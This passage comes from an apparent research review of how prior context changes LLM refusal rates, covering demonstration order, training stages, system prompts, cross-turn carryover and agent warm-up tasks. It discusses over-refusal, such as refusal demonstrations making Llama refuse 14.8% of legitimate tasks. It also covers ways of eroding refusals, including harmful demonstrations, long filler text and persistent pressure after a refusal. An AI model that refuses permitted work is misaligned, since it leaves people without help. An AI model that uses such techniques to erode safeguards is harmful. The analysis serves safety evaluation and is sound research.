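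Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the picture of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. One of their results for Llama fits this explanation better than it fits "dilution". If harmless examples only weakened the effect of the harmful ones, compliance should fall no lower than the cold rate of 33.8%, measured with no demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, it fell to between 15.8% and 19.7% in three of the orders described below. Either the harmless examples had an effect of their own, or so many harmful requests in one conversation made refusal more likely.

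At this mixture, Gemma complied more often than Llama in every order for which the paper gives both figures. In the cold condition, Llama complied more often, by 11 points.

### The same test at three stages of training

Unlike most developers, the OLMo team publishes intermediate versions of its models, so Dai and Patel could repeat the regression after each training stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards replies that pass automatic checks.

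After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was clearly positive at +0.092. By the same arithmetic, 31 harmless demonstrations raise the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38%. β₂ was −0.011 after preference optimization and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, neither significantly different from zero.

Dai and Patel's abstract calls preference optimization "the critical training stage" for this change. Their later wording, that it "coincides with" the change, is safer because the training data changed at the same step. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model family, the preference data included 10,000 synthetic conversations with several turns, and the corresponding sets don't appear in the fine-tuning data. Half of these conversations used related questions or paraphrases as the earlier turns, which resembles a prompt full of demonstrations. Safety prompts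 also made up about 10% of the preference data, compared with 5% of the fine-tuning data. Any of these differences could have made the model less responsive to harmless examples, with or without the switch to learning from pairs. Finding out would require training on the same conversations with both methods.

The supervised fine-tuned version, which showed the amplification, scored best on ordinary safety tests. In *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score was 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference optimization and 89.5 at the end. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during later training, and ended at 3.9%. A developer who chose between versions by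 these scores alone would pick the one whose refusals depended most on harmless earlier text.

### Five orders of the same mixture

For the order experiment, Dai and Patel arranged 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, in five ways. The third column shows the number of harmless demonstrations between the last harmful one and the test request.

| Order | Arrangement | Harmless examples after the last harmful one | Compliance |
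|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful last | 32 harmless, 32 harmful | 0 | Highest |
| Alternating | harmful, harmless, and so on | 1 | Intermediate |
| Random | shuffled | about 1 on average | Intermediate |
| Harmful in the middle | 16 harmless, 32 harmful, 16 harmless | 16 | Lowest |
| Harmful first | 32 harmful, 32 harmless | 32 | Lowest |

Llama, Gemma and OLMo all showed this ranking. Compliance rates in the harmful-last and harmful-first orders differed by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS's compliance rates stayed within one or two points of each other across orders.

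The two orders with the lowest compliance had nearly identical results, although one put the harmful block at the start of the prompt and the other put it in the centre. If demonstrations at the start had extra influence, the harmful-first order would have produced more compliance than the middle one. If influence faded steadily with distance, the middle order would have produced more, because its harmful block is 16 demonstrations closer to the request. Position seems to matter mainly within about the last 16 demonstrations, and a harmful block further back has about the same influence wherever it is.

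This resembles the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, but the last example matters less here. The alternating order ends on a harmless demonstration, yet it led to more compliance than the orders that end with a long run of harmless ones, so several of the latest examples must together affect compliance.

Moving the harmful examples away from the request also moves harmless ones closer to it. Compliance could have dropped because harmful examples were no longer nearby, because harmless ones were, or both. Filling the last positions with neutral text instead would help separate these explanations.

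Dai and Patel repeated the experiment with other mixtures, and the ranking did not always hold. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied more often in the alternating order (72.5%) than in the harmful-last order (68.3%). This result is still consistent with a recency effect. The harmless examples in the alternating prompt run out after 16 pairs, so the last 32 demonstrations before the request are harmful in both orders.

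With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 19.7% of the time when the harmful examples came first and 15.8% when the order was random. This is harder to explain because a random order usually leaves a harmful example within a few places of the request. Dai and Patel suggest that scattering a few harmful examples among many harmless ones dilutes their effect. If so, grouping the harmful examples adds some influence that a simple sum of position weights wouldn't capture.

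With the same mixture of demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests in the harmful-last order and with 22% to 32% in the other four orders. The low end of that range is about its compliance rate without demonstrations. So 16 harmful demonstrations could more than double Gemma's compliance or leave it roughly unchanged, depending on their position.

GPT-OSS was much less sensitive to demonstration order than Gemma. Its compliance rate moved from 9% to 11%, while Gemma's moved from 22% to 51.1%. Percentage points may understate GPT-OSS's sensitivity, because a rate near 10% has little room to fall, but the shifts in log-odds also differ widely, at about 0.2 for GPT-OSS and 1.3 for Gemma.

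For Llama, order may determine whether a mixture raises or lowers compliance. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, Dai and Patel report compliance 7 points above the cold rate, apparently in their default harmful-last order. The two orders differ by 19 points, so compliance in the harmful-first order would be about 12 points below the cold rate. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments, whose figures for Gemma don't quite agree.

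### Copying the format without complying

A model can also pick up the style of the demonstrations without complying. To measure this, Dai and Patel began every demonstration reply with the same short phrase and counted how often the model's own reply began with it. The phrase was neutral in one version and signalled agreement in the other.

Llama copied the neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeable one in 51.5%, so it often opened with an offer to help and then declined. As the harmful share of the demonstrations rose from a quarter to three quarters, Llama's compliance went from 10.5 points below the cold rate to 17 points above it, while its rate of copying the neutral phrase stayed between 86% and 92%. OLMo behaved similarly but copied less. Gemma copied the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals.

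Dai and Patel interpret Gemma's result as an override, in which refusing makes the model drop everything it has picked up about format. The figures would look much the same if the opening words instead influenced whether the model refused, since a model writes those words first and a reply that begins with agreement may be more likely to continue with it. However, another of their results suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Adding the agreeable phrase to the demonstrations lowered Gemma's compliance by 19 to 23 points but raised Llama's and OLMo's by 9 to 16 points.

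Evaluators often give demonstration replies a uniform opening so that a program can read the answers more easily. These results suggest that the wording of the opening can itself change the refusal rate, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. They also suggest that a judge that relies on the first few words would count many of Llama's refusals as compliance, but almost none of Gemma's.

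### How far the order result reaches

Shuffling a list of demonstrations is unlikely to change the refusal rate by 35 points. Dai and Patel compared block orders of two kinds of example, which are extreme arrangements that a shuffle would almost never produce. By kind alone, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples can be arranged in about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways. For their random condition, they report only an average over many shuffles, which hides how much the refusal rate varies between shuffles. Li and colleagues measured this variation for accuracy, but none of these experiments measured it for refusals.

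An equally important limitation is that the prompts contained no refusals. A typical set of safety demonstrations would show the assistant declining harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. It would be a guess to assume that putting the refusals last in such a set has an order effect of the same size.

The demonstration replies were all scripted by a variant of GPT-OSS-20B, so their wording is closer to GPT-OSS's usual style than to Gemma's or Llama's. Dai and Patel also cut long demonstrations off at 2,000 characters. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from how natural the conversation was for each model. It also isn't clear whether replies a model had produced itself would have the same effect.

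Two draws of demonstrations per request are enough for an average over 1,404 requests, but they provide very little information about any single request. If the two replies to a request differ, the cause could be the new demonstrations or the random sampling of words at temperature 0.7. An evaluator usually writes one set of demonstrations and uses it for the whole test. Dai and Patel's averages don't show how much the refusal rate would change if that set were replaced, so the effect of order can't be compared with the effect of selection.

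The largest of the four models has 32 billion parameters, and none is a large commercial system. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence on commercial models in *When Refusals Fail*. They added long stretches of filler text to the prompts of commercial models working as agents. With 200,000 tokens of random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

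Earlier text can evidently raise or lower refusal rates in commercial models too. But filler isn't a demonstration, and when Hadeliya and colleagues compared filler before the task with filler after it, they reported task performance, not refusal rates. GPT-OSS's flat results are another reason not to extrapolate. A commercial model could be as steady as GPT-OSS or as sensitive as Gemma, and measuring its refusal rate with no earlier text wouldn't show which.

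### Examples combined with safety instructions

Deployed models usually have a system prompt, which Dai and Patel's experiments did not vary. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of demonstrations depends on how the system prompt is worded. One version gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, while the other gave it the task of producing safe replies. Both told it to refuse harmful requests.

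The researchers added three demonstrations to each version, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. Each test request was a harmful one they had altered with known jailbreak methods. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the safe rate, which is the share of replies that a judge model labelled safe.

| Model | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
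|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations improve safety by up to 4.5 points with role instructions but reduce it by up to 21.2 points with task instructions. Both figures come from Qwen-7B, but from different kinds of demonstration. The contrast remains when the demonstrations are the same. Ordinary demonstrations raised Qwen-7B's safe rate by 0.6 points with role instructions and lowered it by 21.2 points with task instructions.

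They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points with role instructions and average losses of 6.6 and 8.7 with task instructions. These averages aren't directly comparable, because only the losses include the reasoning model. Over the same four non-reasoning models, the table shows gains of 1.4 and 2.2 and losses of 7.0 and 6.9, so a difference remains. But across all four of their datasets, with the reasoning model included, the average change with role instructions was slightly negative, at −0.6 for ordinary demonstrations and −0.9 for refusals. The harm under task instructions is therefore better supported than the benefit under role instructions.

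Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to dilution of attention, in which the examples compete with the instruction for the model's limited attention. They expect longer examples to do more damage and describe the refusal demonstrations as longer than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones did more damage for Qwen-7B and Llama-2. The study also used only one wording for each type of instruction, so the contrast between the types may partly reflect those two wordings. It kept its three demonstrations in the same order throughout, so it can't show whether order has an effect.

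A safe rate isn't one minus a compliance rate, either. The reasoning version of Pangu refused 86.2% of direct requests made with no jailbreak or system prompt, but its safe rate was 75.0%, so some replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe.

A higher safe rate on harmful requests also leaves open whether the model has become better at recognizing them or simply refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these for system prompts in 13 models. If H is the refusal rate on unsafe requests, F is the refusal rate on safe ones, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, then

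discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Models were more willing to refuse when the prompt put refusing before answering. The average criterion, which is lower when a model is more willing to refuse, was 0.30 with refusing first and 0.55 with answering first, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Order had smaller and less consistent effects on discriminability. The three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from open models.

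Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't vary demonstrations, but Sun and colleagues report results in the same direction. They put refusal demonstrations before legitimate agent tasks. After 20 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B refused 0.8%. Wang and colleagues recommend combining refusal demonstrations with role instructions for the greatest safety. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, part of the safety gain could be over-refusal.

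## Does an earlier refusal or an earlier answer carry over to the next request?

Carryover is the effect of a model's response in one turn on its response in the next. Evaluators write demonstrations in advance, but the model produces its own refusals and answers during a conversation. Carryover matters for any test that sends several items in one conversation, because an early refusal could raise the refusal rate on later items.

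In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly refusals and two other behaviours persist from one turn to the next. They report a large effect for refusal, but most of it could come from how they chose the questions.

### Conversations as a two-state chain

Simhi and colleagues built conversations from existing test sets. For refusal they used SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, another collection of requests that a model should decline. They sorted each set so that every request was followed by the most similar one remaining, then cut the sorted list into conversations. The user makes the requests one after another, and the model's own replies stay in the context. They generated 100 20-turn conversations per dataset with each of three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

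A keyword program labelled each reply, which turns a conversation into a string of refusals and answers. They treated the string as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Counting how often each state follows each other state gives a transition matrix. For SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models, it is:

| Previous reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is an answer |
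|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the next reply did not depend on the previous one, both rows would be p and 1 − p, and the trace would be 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore interpret a trace above 1 as carryover.

Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the difference between the rows:

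trace − 1 = P(refuse | refused) − P(refuse | answered) = 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57

The models refused 57 percentage points more often after a refusal than after an answer. In a two-state Markov chain, this means the effect of the starting state is multiplied by 0.57 at each step, so about 6% of it is left after five steps.

They did the same for hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy, where the model goes along with the user's confidence or self-doubt instead of the facts. The angles in the last column are three-model averages from Simhi and colleagues' project page.

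| Behaviour and dataset | Chance of repeating the behaviour | Trace | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 1.57 | 51.9° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 1.59 | 42.3° |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 0.55 | 1.33 | 21.6° |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but sure | 0.25 | 1.14 | 24.8° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 1.13 | 10.9° |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 1.12 | 11.1° |

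To measure the angle, Simhi and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state at the first word of each reply. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model has computed at that point. They averaged the hidden states for refusals and, separately, for other replies, then took the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, a larger angle went with a larger trace (Spearman correlation 0.78). They describe a model with a high trace and a wide angle as "geometrically trapped" by its history.

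In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified one direction in the hidden states of each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for 11 categories of refusal were often quite dissimilar.

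### The same trace without any carryover

Consecutive requests in these conversations are similar by design. A model that refuses one request about forging documents will probably refuse the next one too, even if the first is not in its context. A high trace could therefore result from the similarity of the requests alone, without any carryover between them.

An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half of the topics and 10% on the other half, and the conversation has no influence on it at all. Two consecutive requests always come from the same topic. Then

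P(refuse both) = ½ · 0.9² + ½ · 0.1² = 0.41

P(refuse the second | refused the first) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

The case is symmetrical, so an answer also follows an answer with probability 0.82. The trace, which is the sum of the two repeat probabilities, is 1.64. That is higher than either of the published values for refusal, even though the carryover is zero.

More generally, if p is a topic's refusal rate and p̄ is the average over topics, a model with no carryover has

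trace = 1 + Var(p) / [ p̄ · (1 − p̄) ]

The trace then measures how much refusal rates differ between topics. Ordinary refusal rates can reproduce the published figures for Do-Not-Answer to two decimals. If a model refuses 95% of requests on 70% of the topics and 20% of requests on the rest, the formula gives a trace of 1.59. A refusal is followed by another refusal with probability 0.89, and an answer by another answer with probability 0.70.

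On SORRY-Bench, the most similar remaining request may often be the same request in different words, rather than another request on the same topic. Xie and colleagues supplemented their 440 base requests with 8,800 reworded versions. Simhi and colleagues report question pools of 5,000 and filtered out translation prompts, which suggests that they included the rewordings.

Shuffling the requests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the trace will fall. When Simhi and colleagues put the requests in random order, the trace fell to 1.09 on SORRY-Bench and 1.04 on Do-Not-Answer, and they conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. But shuffling would also lower the trace in the invented case above, from 1.64 to 1.00, because the chance of refusing would then be 0.5 whatever came before.

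Two of their other checks have the same problem. The relation between trace and angle disappeared when they alternated between two topics, and it returned when only the request just before the current one shared its topic. Both results would also appear if similar requests simply got similar replies.

They also looked further back, comparing a run of refusals with a run whose earliest reply was an answer. The difference was largest when that reply was one step back, and smaller but still positive at two and three steps. In the invented case, the differences at one, two and three steps are 0.64, 0.39 and 0.08. The older replies help predict the next one because they help identify the topic.

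The angle seems to measure how different refusing and answering are inside the model, and is little evidence of whether the last reply affects the next. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction with single prompts, so a model can represent refusals distinctly without any conversation history. Similarly, Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench was 66.5° in the sorted conversations and 69.0° in the shuffled ones, although the average trace dropped almost to 1 in the shuffled ones.

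When a model switched between refusing and answering on Do-Not-Answer, its hidden state turned through only 74% to 81% of the full angle. This could be carryover from the previous response. It could also be that requests a model answers right after refusing a similar one tend to be borderline, with hidden states somewhere between refusing and answering.

### Holding the question fixed

Simhi and colleagues don't include the obvious control, which is to send the same requests with no earlier turns and measure how often the model refuses each one. Every conversation in their refusal experiments opens with a demonstration in which the assistant declines a harmful request, so all of their comparisons are between one conversation history and another.

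They do include a partial control, for Llama only. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that questions would recur, and kept those that followed a refusal in at least one conversation and an answer in at least one other. Each remaining question appears in both cases, so differences between topics can't produce the result in the same way.

| Dataset | Sorted by similarity | Shuffled | Same question, different history (Llama) |
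|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user sure | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

(The last column adds up the two probabilities that they report for each dataset. Their row labels look swapped compared with the main results, but that doesn't affect the sum.)

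With the question fixed, Llama refused about 17 points more often after a refusal than after an answer on SORRY-Bench, and 5 points more often on Do-Not-Answer. Simhi and colleagues present this as consistent with their main results. The effect has the same direction, but it is far smaller than the 57 or 59 points found there, even considering that those figures are averages over three models. The claim that refusal carries over most strongly also does not hold here, since sycophancy has the highest value.

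Even the 17 points may not come from the earlier refusal itself. The conversations with an earlier refusal usually also had a different earlier request from the other conversations. A more alarming request could make the model more cautious about the next one whether or not it had refused, which would still be an effect of context but not carryover from the refusal.

Conversation history makes some difference. Llama sometimes refused a question in one conversation and answered it in another, and sampling can't explain this because Llama always output its most likely next word. In the sorted conversations, this happened with 9.7% of the repeated SORRY-Bench requests and 16.4% of the repeated Do-Not-Answer requests.

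The keyword program counted any reply containing "don't" or "cannot" as a refusal, so it could mislabel an answer that advised the user against something. In a manual check of 900 replies covering all three behaviours, 6.5% of labels were wrong. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not on the refusal datasets, because the providers' filters would have interfered. In the main text they describe history as systematically biasing later replies, but they acknowledge in an appendix that their work doesn't strictly demonstrate causality.

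### One request after two kinds of history

An experiment can avoid the problem of similar items by sending the same final request in every arm and setting the conversation history before it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* with 3R-Bench, which contains 150 real questions from the security section of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Three experts sorted the questions into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. An ambiguous question might come from someone testing their own system or from someone breaking into another person's.

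In the main comparison, the conversation contains the same request three times. The assistant's first two replies are scripted, and either both refuse or both accept. The tested model then replies to the third request. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on the 50 ambiguous questions, which gives 400 question-model pairs. They tested each pair with no earlier turns, after two refusals, and after two acceptances.

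| Reply to the final request | Cold | After two refusals | After two acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 75.3% | 57.8% | 81.0% |
| Limited help | 19.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Refusal by the model | 2.3% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Blocked by the provider | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Full compliance was 23 percentage points higher after acceptances than after refusals, with a 95% interval of 17 to 30 points. Of the 400 pairs, 106 had full compliance only after the accepted history and 13 only after the refused one. The request was the same within each pair, so similarity between items can't explain the difference.

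Two scripted refusals lowered full compliance by 17.5 points compared with the cold condition, but raised the model's own refusals by only 6.5 points. Most of the drop in full compliance came from the model giving limited help instead, such as a general explanation without the operational detail. The measured carryover effect would therefore be large if a judge counted everything short of full compliance as refusal, but modest if it counted any substantial help as fulfilment.

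Earlier refusals affected compliance more than earlier acceptances did, and their effect was easier to reproduce. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 questions and five models, generating three replies per condition. Compliance was 93.0% with no history, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. The drop after refusals was about as large as before, but the gain after acceptances disappeared, and the high compliance with no history had left little room for one.

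Earlier refusals also had little effect on clearly harmless questions. After two scripted refusals, the eight models still fully answered these questions in 397 of 400 cases. An over-refusal test that contains only plainly safe requests might therefore miss carryover.

The models differed a great deal. After a history of refusals, GLM-5's compliance fell from 76% to 38%, while Qwen3-Next's fell only from 96% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 94% of the ambiguous questions with no history, 78% after refusals and 70% after acceptances, so acceptances lowered its compliance more than refusals did. With 50 questions per model and one reply to each, the smaller differences could be noise.

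When a user repeats a refused request word for word, the model may refuse again for consistency with its earlier decision or because it treats the repetition as suspicious. Neither effect would necessarily carry over to a new request. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with a control on 20 ambiguous questions, in which the earlier accepted request was an unrelated one about resetting a password. Compliance was 42% after refusals of the same request, 68% after the unrelated acceptance and 77% after acceptances of the same request.

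So the content of the accepted request accounts for only 9 of the 35 points between the extremes. However, the control has no arm in which the test request follows an unrelated refusal, as a typical test item would. Jordan includes such an arm, and lets each model write its own reply to the unrelated request instead of scripting a refusal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight tested models, also labelled all the replies. That might have biased the labels towards its own style, but three experts reviewed 200 labels from the cold and scripted-history tests and confirmed every one after discussion.

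### Earlier help can also lower compliance

Earlier help from the assistant does not always lead to more help. Yang and colleagues scripted longer dialogues in which the assistant had already worked on parts of the same task, and ended them with a request for another version of the result. On 75 questions and eight models, full compliance fell from 74.2% without the earlier dialogue to 57.2% with it, and refusals rose from 3.8% to 27.0%.

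This comparison is less controlled than the one with two repeated exchanges, because the final message differs from the cold request in its wording as well as in what precedes it. The drop in compliance is still large, and it was even larger, from 78.0% to 39.0%, with repeated replies to a smaller set of questions.

One possible explanation is that the longer dialogue makes the purpose of the task easier to recognise. Of the replies that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. Yang and colleagues thought of this count after seeing the results, and they do not treat it as evidence of what the models recognised. Full answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so at least some of the extra caution was misplaced.

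Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, complied more often after the dialogue. They were also the only models with provider blocks on the cold versions of these questions (29 in total), and neither had any after the dialogue. Part of their increase in compliance may therefore come from the provider's filter rather than the models.

### Refusals that spread through a product

Filters can also produce what looks like very strong carryover. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tested the ChatGPT website while it ran GPT-5.1. In 30 conversations, he uploaded a watermarked photo of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark, which it refused to do. It then refused to recreate the room without copying the photo. After that, he asked for four ordinary images, including one of a coffee cup on a table, and then for a short computer program.

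ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 ordinary image requests. In ten control conversations without the photo and the refused requests, it refused none of 40 such requests. It wrote the program every time in both conditions.

An effect this large doesn't need a sophisticated statistical test, but its cause is unclear. The control conversations had no uploaded image, so the photo could have triggered the later refusals. A fairer control would have uploaded the same photo and asked an acceptable question about it. Text requests still worked, which suggests a check attached to image generation, perhaps one that covers the whole conversation, though DeVilling could not inspect the system. In 13 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the block to the earlier requests, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of its cause.

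DeVilling ran and labelled every conversation himself, on one day and through one website. He reports that the effect didn't fade over about ten minutes, though he says he didn't record timings systematically in the first 20 conversations. The result is best read as a fact about one product in November 2025. It still gives evaluators a reason to test through the interface their users have, because an API might not have the same check.

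### Whether a refusal lasts

An early refusal doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing, and for some models it offers little protection. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, reports how often a model that first refuses a harmful request eventually completes it under continued pressure. The share was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The low shares don't prove that the earlier refusal carried over, since a model that judged each message independently could also keep refusing.

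A model that has refused a request should answer it if the user turns out to have a harmless purpose. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built CarryOnBench to test whether models do this. They took 398 harmful-looking requests from SORRY-Bench, gave each a harmless purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some conversations, the user explains the purpose after the first reply. In others, the user only objects, rephrases the request or says something like "I see".

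Zheng and colleagues measured the share of the harmless information needed by the user that the model supplied, rather than a refusal rate. They used a checklist of about 18 items per request. The first reply covered between 10.5% and 37.6%, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, coverage had risen to between 37.0% and 75.2% with an explanation, but only to between 15.3% and 49.6% without one.

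They also put the request and the explanation together in a single cold prompt, which tests for carryover. If an initial refusal made later replies more restrictive, models should cover less of the checklist when the explanation comes in a later turn. Of the 14 models, 13 covered more in the conversation than in the cold prompt, and the other, DeepSeek-V3.1, came within about one point. The comparison favours the conversations, because an item counts if any of several replies contains it, while the cold prompt gets only one reply. That advantage could hide a small carryover effect.

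Conversations that began with no useful information recovered more after an explanation than those that began with a partial answer. The user's next message mattered more than persistence did. Replies covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply when the user explained the purpose, and 7.1 points less when the user only objected.

The recovery reduced safety by an amount that varied between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, where scores of 4 and above mean harmful content, the worst reply in a conversation with explanations scored 0.6 points higher than the first reply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 points higher for Qwen3-Next. Both models had averaged 1.5 on the first reply, so they would have appeared equally safe in a test that stopped there.

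## Do harmless warm-up turns make a model refuse more or less?

Majority label bias implies that harmless warm-up turns should lower the refusal rate. If the assistant has already helped five times, helping is the most frequent response so far, so the model should be more likely to help again even when the sixth request is harmful.

Most of the evidence suggests that harmless warm-up turns make models refuse more. When Dai and Patel added harmless demonstrations to harmful ones, two of their four models complied less. Jordan found that after answering a single harmless question, all nine commercial models tested were less likely to comply with the next request. The most detailed evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful one.

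### Ordinary tasks first, then a harmful one

The SODA benchmark (Safety Over Depth for Agents) has 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a clinic's patient records, each with three to eight tools. A user first asks for routine jobs, such as checking a balance or paying an electricity bill, and the agent does them by calling the tools. The user then makes one of 400 harmful requests that the same tools could carry out, such as placing orders with a stolen card. The routine jobs are unrelated to safety, and the model generates its own replies to them.

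Claude Opus 4.6 read each whole conversation and judged whether the agent had performed a harmful action or intended to. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the agent did neither, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Cold | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 | +52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 | +38.3 |
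| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 | +28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 | +14.3 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | +13.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | +8.9 |

All seven models behaved more safely after 20 tasks than in the cold condition. Sun and colleagues call the rise in safety monotonic, which is slightly too strong because Gemma-4-26B fell from 87.7% after one task to 85.8% after three. The models also improved at different speeds. Llama-3.1-8B made nearly two thirds of its gain after one task, while Qwen3-4B had hardly changed by then.

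Warm-up tasks greatly change how models compare. The gap between the safest and least safe models is 77.2 points in the cold condition and 34.0 points after 20 tasks. Two pairs of models also swap places. Gemma-4-4B starts 2.7 points ahead of Qwen3-30B and ends 4.1 points behind it, and Qwen3.5-9B starts 9.0 points ahead of Qwen3-4B and ends 5.1 points behind.

Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since Gemma-4-26B had only 17 points left to gain. In log-odds, its shift is 0.8, larger than the 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-4B. But Llama-3.1-8B shifts by 3.1, so the models do differ in how much they respond to the warm-up.

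A system-prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests didn't remove the warm-up effect, and it made the models' safety ranking change more. With that instruction, Qwen3.5-9B was the second safest of the seven models with no warm-up tasks, at 78.6%, and the least safe after 20, at 78.8%, because the models that had scored lower overtook it. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 14.8% to 87.4%, a bigger increase than without the instruction.

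Sun and colleagues repeated the warm-up on two existing benchmarks. On AgentHarm, which has 176 explicitly harmful agent tasks, a warm-up of 20 ordinary tasks raised the safe rate by an average of 23 points. Qwen3.5-9B fell from third place to last, though only by a single task. On Agent Safety Bench, where many of the 2,000 requests are borderline and a different model acts as judge, the average gain was 8 points. All seven models improved on both benchmarks, but the size of the improvement evidently depends on the requests, the judge, or both.

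These figures measure safe behaviour, which is a wider category than refusal. An agent that misunderstands a harmful request, or asks a question and never acts, may count as safe without having declined anything. The results therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the model refusing.

### Requests or replies?

To find out which part of the warm-up matters, Sun and colleagues replaced only the agent's replies, only the user's ordinary requests, or both. The table shows the safe rate after 20 turns for each combination, averaged over all seven models and separately for four of them.

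| User's turns | Agent's replies | Average | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cold) | None | 47.2 | 5.7 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 53.1 |
| Real | Real | 72.2 | 57.8 | 61.9 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
| Real | Short agreement | 81.3 | 90.5 | 85.8 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Real | Random text | 84.5 | 91.7 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 75.8 |
| Real | Empty | 71.4 | 49.9 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 59.9 |
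| Random text | Real | 63.6 | 60.5 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 72.7 |
| Empty | Real | 61.9 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 56.7 | 67.5 |
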